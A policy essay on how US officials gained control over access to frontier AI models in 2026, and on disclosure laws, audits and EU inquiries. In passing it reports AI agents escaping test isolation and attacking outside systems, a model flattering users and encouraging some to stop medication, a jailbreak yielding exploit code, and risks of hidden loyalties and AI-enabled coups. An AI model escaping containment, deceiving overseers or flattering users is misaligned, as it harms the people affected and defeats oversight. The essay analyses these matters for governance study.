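An executive order instructs government agencies, but it cannot compel private companies unless a law gives the president that power. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross it.

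The agencies had to design a voluntary framework in the same 60 days. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order's 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, and nothing in the order limits how long they may have exclusive access. A model could spend 30 days with the government and then six months with chosen companies without breaching the order. For a hospital without early access, the six months would matter far more than the 30 days. News reports often misdescribe the 30-day period. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a review before public release.

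The order does not define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one. A separate instruction to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", hints at who might qualify. If officials chose partners like these, the list would include organisations much smaller than those Anthropic favoured for Project Glasswing. But the order does not require officials to publish the partners' names, and it gives rejected organisations no way to appeal. Under its last section, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

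The US government had tested new models before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US standards agency, NIST, already had agreements to receive major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The larger change was that the government now helped choose who else gets a model. Besides learning what a model can do through testing, officials gained influence over every company that hopes to be chosen as a partner.

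The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argues that to impose such a requirement lawfully, the administration would have needed either a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves those powers.

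### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off worldwide, although the directive did not order a general shutdown.

The department used export controls. Under American rules, letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can count as exporting it, which is why the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter lifting the controls, under which Anthropic was "no longer required" to have a licence for such transfers.

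*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the directive starkly contradicts the June order. Legally, the two are compatible, because the order disclaimed only new powers and Commerce relied on existing ones. The complaint is fairer as a matter of policy, because Commerce took a model off the market ten days after the president had promised developers that the framework would not become a licensing system.

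Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had reached a similar view. Officials may have known more than they told the company, but outsiders could not judge whether the directive was justified because the letter did not explain it.

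On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to its strongest models, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and its reports on attackers before publication. Some of these promises built on earlier cooperation, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its main product.

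### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on 26 June it instead began a preview for about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this and that OpenAI had told officials which customers were taking part. The company objected to this process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

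OpenAI's statement documents a request and a list that officials saw, but it doesn't establish that officials approved each name. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The most far-reaching claim, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, is also the least well supported. CNBC reported it on 17 July, citing two unnamed people. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

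The White House denies that it runs an approval system. It says participation is "voluntary", and the June order disclaims any preclearance requirement. But when the controls on Fable ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He may have meant only the export controls, but he publicly described the government as approving a commercial AI model.

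Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to companies that refuse. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise concludes that the order set up involuntary preapproval in practice. Neither has direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed. But its main rival had lost its best model overnight two weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have been reckless to ignore that.

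### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that two days later the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 5 August, the day after officials met large technology companies, Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models.

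Such an exemption would stop the framework from concentrating power over open models, since their developers would not need anyone's consent. It would also weaken the security argument for the framework, because officials would review hosted models, which a company can withdraw if something goes wrong, but not open models, which nobody can recall. Much depends on whether the "lower-cost" models are also less capable, which outsiders cannot tell without the text.

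In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Officials had previewed the rules for a selected group of companies in August, and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The signatories argue that secrecy entrenches the largest companies, which can plan their budgets, safeguards and launch dates around rules that start-ups have not read.

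Companies that wanted to use the models were confused too. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called a place in the trusted-partner programme perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Secrecy about entry to such a programme favours companies with good contacts in Washington, even if every official is honest, because a rural hospital, unlike a company with a lobbyist, may not know whom to ask.

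The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed who had access to it among many open questions. The administration has been more open about the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed on 29 September. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

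The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all of this remains voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They might have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not determine who gets a restricted model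 or how officials choose the recipients.

### What foreign users lost

The June directive named foreigners, but Americans also lost access for most of its nineteen days. Access returned first to a set of American organisations, which Commerce approved to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Some of these partners run power, water or health services. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not cover, but they had no say in when they would get Mythos 5.

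A known software flaw puts a hospital in Lyon at the same risk as one in Ohio. If the American hospital gets the better tool first, attackers have more time to use the flaw in France. The delay in June may have done little damage because it was short. A longer one would weaken defences in countries whose governments had done nothing wrong, and could also expose American companies that depend on foreign suppliers with the same flaws.

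An order meant to improve control over the use of an American company's models can reduce technical control over them, because some of the people who test and correct the models are presumably foreign.

Developers may prepare for the next directive by checking users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. With them, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for Americans, which would have been better for Americans but worse for everyone else. In June, millions of American customers had the same reason as foreign ones to want a quick settlement. If Americans keep their access next time, foreign customers might have to object alone.

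Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the American limits could also help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents American companies from sharing models with allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has evidently had access to Mythos 5, since it compared the model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an ally that relies on such access still doesn't know which rule protects it.

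### Where the power went

The executive branch gained the most power. It secured earlier access to new models and, if the reports are right, a decisive say over who else gets them. It also learned that a single letter could take a product off the market the same day. Customers in OpenAI's preview had twelve days with a model that their competitors could not use. Large developers lost some freedom over their launches, but they saw the framework before smaller rivals did.

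Congress gained no power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were making decisions company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Several senators had to write to the administration to ask about the framework.

A few executives already controlled access before June, so some of this power moved from them to a few officials. But the executives had decided separately. A security firm that Anthropic rejected in May could still apply to OpenAI. If CNBC's sources are right, the same officials could now refuse it at both companies. The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was defending in court its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". A developer in that position has to consider whether officials might use their other powers against it if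 it objects to their decisions on access.

Revenge is too simple an explanation for the directive. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and the Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts the administration, accepts that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate. But because the process was secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was honest or vindictive.

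The government's hold on the technology was also short-lived, since no American official could decide who received the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

Access limits made the concentration of power possible in 2026, and the lack of legal constraints determined how far it went. Defenders of open weights can fairly claim that the events support them, since no letter would have stopped people from using a model they had already downloaded. But officials could have published their rules and given reasons while the weights stayed closed, and a published statute covering the same models would have left the White House much less discretion.

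### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider a much more serious danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a state illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that need, and with it an old protection against tyranny.

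A head of government might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

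The argument about exclusive access depends on five assumptions. AI must surpass experts in the skills that matter for taking power. One project must get well ahead of the rest, perhaps because its models speed up its own research or because a government merges the leading companies. A handful of people must be able to use its strongest systems secretly. The systems must follow their orders, even illegal ones. And other institutions must be too slow to respond.

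The evidence from 2026 supports some of these assumptions better than others. Models have advanced most in hacking, but no developer of a released model has kept a lead there for long. Unreleased models may be further ahead. A developer's own staff have the most exclusive access, followed by any agency that gets a covered model before the other partners.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI agents would obey the plotters. Plotters who relied on agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might lose control of them too. Better technical control would remove this obstacle. Reliable obedience makes a model safer if its operators are accountable to others but more dangerous if they aren't, so progress in technical control makes public control more important.

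Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments. Developers should train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's chief executive and the head of state, seize power illegally. They should have the models audited for hidden loyalties, be open about what the models can do, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should write rules for their own use of AI, strengthen oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

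Several institutions can share access to a model without its weights being published. A congressional office and an independent regulator could each use a restricted model to check what the president's agencies were doing, without making it available to criminals. Publishing the weights would end exclusive access more completely, but it would give up control over how the model is used.

The American arrangements meet these standards only in part. They place new models with more than one organisation, which is better than leaving them with the developer alone. But officials who all answer to the president help choose the recipients, under rules that legislators have not been able to read. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a White House that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart.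 Nothing in the published order would prevent or reveal this. It would fall far short of a coup, but repeated advantages of this kind could help a governing party stay in power without openly breaking the law.

### Lawful authority and unchecked discretion

Somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous release, and few of the administration's critics deny it. Even as it switched off its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should have statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress agrees that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. If no official could block a release, the decision would stay with the company that profits from it. Officials may also have to act within hours, on intelligence they cannot make public.

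This is a good argument for having the power, but it justifies little of the secrecy in 2026. Urgency is a reason to let officials act before they explain, but they should still explain afterwards. The argument also doesn't apply to the partner list, since nobody has to decide within hours, and in secret, which banks and hospitals qualify.

Officials exercise lawful authority when a rule defines what they may decide and an independent party can check whether they followed it. If they could decide either way and nobody could show that they were wrong, they have unchecked discretion. The table compares rules that would replace such discretion with lawful authority to what happened in 2026.

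| Rule | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A statute states when officials may stop a release | Commerce used general export controls |
| Developers can find out in advance which models are covered | The threshold is classified, though officials may share assessments with developers |
| The developer gets written reasons | Anthropic received a letter without details |
| Every stage has a time limit | The order limits government access before partners get a model, but not the partners' head start |
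| Any organisation that meets published criteria can become a partner | The order contains no criteria, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October |
| A court or other independent body can review a refusal | The order creates no enforceable right |
| Legislators receive reports and can overrule the decision | Senators had to ask for information |

The rule about partners would do most to prevent favouritism. Under an invitation system, an organisation depends on the goodwill of whoever draws up the list. If every organisation that met the criteria had a right to access, officials who wanted to exclude one would have to show that it didn't meet them. A political party's request would then be judged by the same criteria as its opponent's.

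The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model in an emergency. The law would require disclosure, let the developer challenge the restriction in court and perhaps let Congress overrule the president. Under such a law, Commerce could still have sent its letter on the afternoon of 12 June. But it would then have had to defend its evidence, and a judge could have asked why Fable had to go offline for something that weaker models could also do.

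Congress has several bills to work from. The Center for American Progress regards the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such rules. Tech Policy Press describes another, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would add transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

Legal rules restrain officials who accept that courts and legislatures can overrule them. A group ready to seize power would ignore these rules, and protection would then have to come from models that refuse illegal orders, records that the group cannot erase, and other institutions with AI of similar strength. These safeguards take time to build, so they have to be in place before anyone needs them.

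## Whether disclosure gives outsiders control over developers

Courts, legislators and customers can correct only the decisions they know about, which is one reason nearly everyone in the dispute over access supports transparency. Defenders of open weights want outsiders to be able to inspect models. Those who would limit access want test results and incident reports from the companies that don't release their weights. The companies accept much of this. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois safety law of July 2026, although it requires yearly audits, which no other state does.

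People who call for transparency differ over what companies should disclose, who should see it and what those readers can do about it. One person may want a company to tell the public how it trained a model. Another may want the company to tell a regulator, in confidence, that something went wrong, or to let a few experts read its internal data. A journalist can embarrass a company but can't fine it, and an outside evaluator may understand the evidence better than any official but have no authority.

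### From a revealed fact to a changed decision

Disclosure gives outsiders control only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone reveals a fact that matters, such as a failed safety test.
2. Someone competent to judge the fact reads it.
3. That reader, or somebody who trusts the reader, has the power to respond, for instance by fining the company or taking business elsewhere.
4. The developer changes course.

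Hygiene ratings get restaurant owners to clean up because an inspector looks at the kitchen, diners understand the score on the door, and they can eat somewhere else. Each step is harder with frontier AI because few people can judge the evidence, there are few rivals to switch to, and the people a model harms may never have been its developer's customers.

A developer also cannot disclose what it does not know. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, but no reporting deadline would have helped outsiders until the company understood what was happening.

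### Why restricted models need more disclosure

People who can use a model can check some of its developer's claims. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a change OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, encouraged some to stop taking their medication, and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, but so many users complained online that the company withdrew the change about a week later.

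Far fewer people can notice such a fault in a restricted model. About 200 organisations could use Claude Mythos by June 2026, and they had reasons to complain quietly, since Anthropic can end their access at its sole discretion. Most were looking for software flaws, so they would have had little occasion to see how the model treats a patient or a frightened teenager. Everybody else had to rely on Anthropic's account of the model and on the few outsiders Anthropic let test it.

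Outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. They learned that OpenAI's Internal Model 1 existed because it had attacked somebody. The more a developer restricts access, the more public control depends on what the developer discloses, so people who support access limits have the strongest reason to demand disclosure.

### Four laws compared

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier AI developers share most of their wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a national standard in practice, because the large developers do business in all three states. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and that regulators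 presume a company following the Code complies.

The table's entries on the American laws come from the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its EU entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the law firm BCLP for incident deadlines, Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for dates, and The Next Web's August 2026 reporting for fines.

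| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
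| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | To the EU's AI Office, before release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Outside checks | No audit | No audit | Yearly independent audit | Reports must cover external evaluations |
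| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when they bring in outsiders, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they manage the dangers of internal use. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes developers' published promises enforceable, which is the most useful thing these laws do for public control. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

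None of the three laws lets officials stop a release because the published risks are too high. Only the state attorney general can sue to have a developer fined, so a member of the public who thinks a company has broken its framework must persuade the attorney general to act. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer classed as large. Developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones, so a start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money could break the reporting rule without risking that fine.

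The public learns least about models that developers use only internally, which it also cannot test. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available for others to use, even if only to vetted partners, but not for internal use. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. California, New York and Illinois all exempt these summaries, and the incident reports, from public-records laws. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, and must publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

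The reporting deadlines are short, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it kills or injures somebody. They must also report harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI's agents did get around their isolation, but whether they "deceived" anyone is debatable. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the incident, even though it was serious enough for the company to quarantine a model's weights.

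The EU's rules fit the Hugging Face case better because they require serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported even if nobody is hurt. But they also have a gap, because the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

New York's law may be the easiest to fix. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, which might require more reporting after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's technology department only makes yearly recommendations about whom the law should cover.

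### What an audit in Illinois can achieve

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

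The audit helps get the evidence to a competent reader, but it does less to give outsiders power over the developer. The auditor can see the evidence but cannot order the developer to do anything. The attorney general can seek a fine but has a right only to the redacted report, and so may never read the most damaging paragraph if it is a trade secret. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

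Other governments are considering audits. A draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Licensing would give officials some control over the auditors who read the evidence, even where the officials cannot read it themselves.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

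The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure disclosure by AI companies. Its newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and who can get access; and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, and discussed the scores with the companies.

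Companies in the Index scored 41 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, users and effects on society. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so outsiders could not tell how much of a high test score came from memorized material.

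Part of the fall comes from how the Index was compiled. The researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. Companies that prepare their own reports also tend to score higher, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare one in 2025, compared with 74% the year before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

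Publishing weights is no substitute for these disclosures. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than other developers, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba only 26.

The Index counts what companies disclose, so a high score doesn't mean anyone used the information. A company earns one point for disclosing its water use, the same as for disclosing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Wan and colleagues think the big American developers score in the middle because they want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. If so, a bad ranking puts some pressure on a company, but only until it is no worse than its competitors.

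These scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so the next edition should show whether the law has made large developers more open. Counting the documents they publish will not measure the documents' quality, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk, a weakness most readers would not have noticed.

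### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied the tokens METR used to analyse the data.

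METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the speed-up was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

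Readers could not check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

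The public therefore got a conclusion and had to trust METR about the evidence behind it. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but it leaves people to draw large conclusions from little evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculated that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR had warned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither Mowshowitz nor his critics can check his forecast against that evidence.

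METR's access was most valuable where it let an outsider compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was.

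METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The review also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on models it expected to build rather than on observations of current ones.

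METR had no power to make Anthropic do this. The timing suggests that METR's review mattered, but Anthropic also had investors to consider, since a company can be liable for misleading statements in such a filing. Admitting that progress is fast also does not in itself slow it down. OpenAI made a more practical change in 2026 by widening its monitoring of AI systems inside the company after an outside review found gaps.

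### The EU's inquiries

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

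Unlike METR, the Commission could act on the facts. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines. It also employs officials to read technical evidence. If the inquiries end in new requirements for isolating test systems, disclosure will have led to a kind of public control that no American state law provides.

It is unclear whether the Commission may use its powers here. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. The companies may have further arguments because OpenAI never planned to sell Internal Model 1 and the attack took place before the power to fine took effect. As in the American states, the law is weakest where a developer uses a model it does not intend to release.

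The inquiries could also make companies less candid. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins voluntarily. A company that had never looked would have had nothing to publish and might now face no investigation. To avoid rewarding companies for not looking, regulators could require every developer to conduct such searches and punish concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

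### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Outsiders got a faster result in June 2026 without a regulator. AI researchers protested that Anthropic was secretly switching Fable 5 users to a weaker model when it suspected distillation, and within two days the company made the switch visible.

The researchers had practical reasons to complain. A researcher who studies a model by sending it thousands of systematic questions can look very much like someone trying to copy it. A hidden switch to another model could lead the researcher to publish that model's results as Fable's. Ordinary buyers, too, might have paid for one model and judged it by the work of another.

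Disclosure led to a change within days here because the people who objected understood the problem and Anthropic wanted their business and goodwill. Fable was also on sale to the public. If Anthropic had hidden a similar limit in a model that only its approved partners could use, fewer people could have protested, and they would have risked more by doing so.

Anthropic gave up very little, however. It began telling users about the limit, and the researchers had won the right to know which model was answering them. But Anthropic kept the limit and still decided what counted as suspicious and who got the weaker model. State law might not have required even the notice. SB 53 obliges developers to publish generally applicable restrictions on a model's uses, and Anthropic could have argued that choosing which model replies does not restrict anyone's use.

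### Rivals, attackers and secrets

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is a serious one for people who worry about the pace of AI. If the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help every competitor go faster, including companies with weaker safeguards. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers of the redacted page could not tell which motive the company had.

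Disclosure could also help attackers. A full account of how agents escaped from a test might show a criminal which weaknesses to look for, and a developer that explains exactly what its filters catch makes them easier to get past. California's legislators kept incident reports out of the public records on similar grounds, saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

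Supporters of transparency reply with tiered disclosure, in which the public, experts and officials see different amounts. The public gets the conclusions and an explanation of what is missing. Experts who have agreed to confidentiality get the evidence and report whether it supports the conclusions. When Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people relying on it, METR (2026) reviewed both the unredacted report and Anthropic's redactions. This gives the public a second opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

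The state laws adopt part of this idea. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years. The developer alone decides what to redact, and only the auditors in Illinois have a duty to check its decisions. The laws also set no date when redactions must end. Developers could publish the details of an escape once they and others had fixed the weakness that allowed it, as researchers do with software flaws.

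Tiered disclosure gives outsiders control over developers only if those with privileged access can trigger action on what they find. Otherwise, it mostly reassures people. An evaluator who finds a serious danger while bound by a confidentiality agreement needs permission to take the evidence to a regulator, and the regulator needs the power to act on it.

### Disclosure in place of action

A more political objection is that legislators may settle for transparency when they cannot agree on anything stronger. California's history supports this. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated the most powerful models more heavily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" than its predecessor and "very light-touch", and said it used transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

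Companies have obvious reasons to prefer publishing their own framework to obeying someone else's. They can also point to a long document when critics ask for limits. Disclosure used this way does the most harm when legislators treat it as sufficient, because more years of careful reports would not stop a dangerous training run.

Still, governments often cannot write good limits until they know what goes on inside companies, and requiring a developer to report on internal use every few months forces it to assess that use. Legislators could also decide in advance what a disclosure will lead to. For example, if a developer's own tests showed that a model had crossed a published threshold, the law could require the developer to stop using the model internally until an outside evaluator had approved its safeguards. Companies already publish such thresholds, but they also decide whether they have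 crossed them and what happens next. METR's doubts about Anthropic's August report show why that is unsatisfactory.

### Researchers, users and whistleblowers

Disclosure laws rely mostly on companies' descriptions of themselves. Outside researchers can produce facts that a company would not have looked for, but they need the company's cooperation to study a closed model. Wan and colleagues look for, among other things, a policy on giving researchers free credits, special access beyond what customers get, and a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith. Mozilla's proposal for an independent body to arrange access would go further.

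The terms on which outside researchers get access matter as much as the access itself. METR's right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence did Anthropic little harm and let readers know that the published evidence was incomplete. Without such a right, a researcher might have to publish a partial result as though it were complete, or publish nothing.

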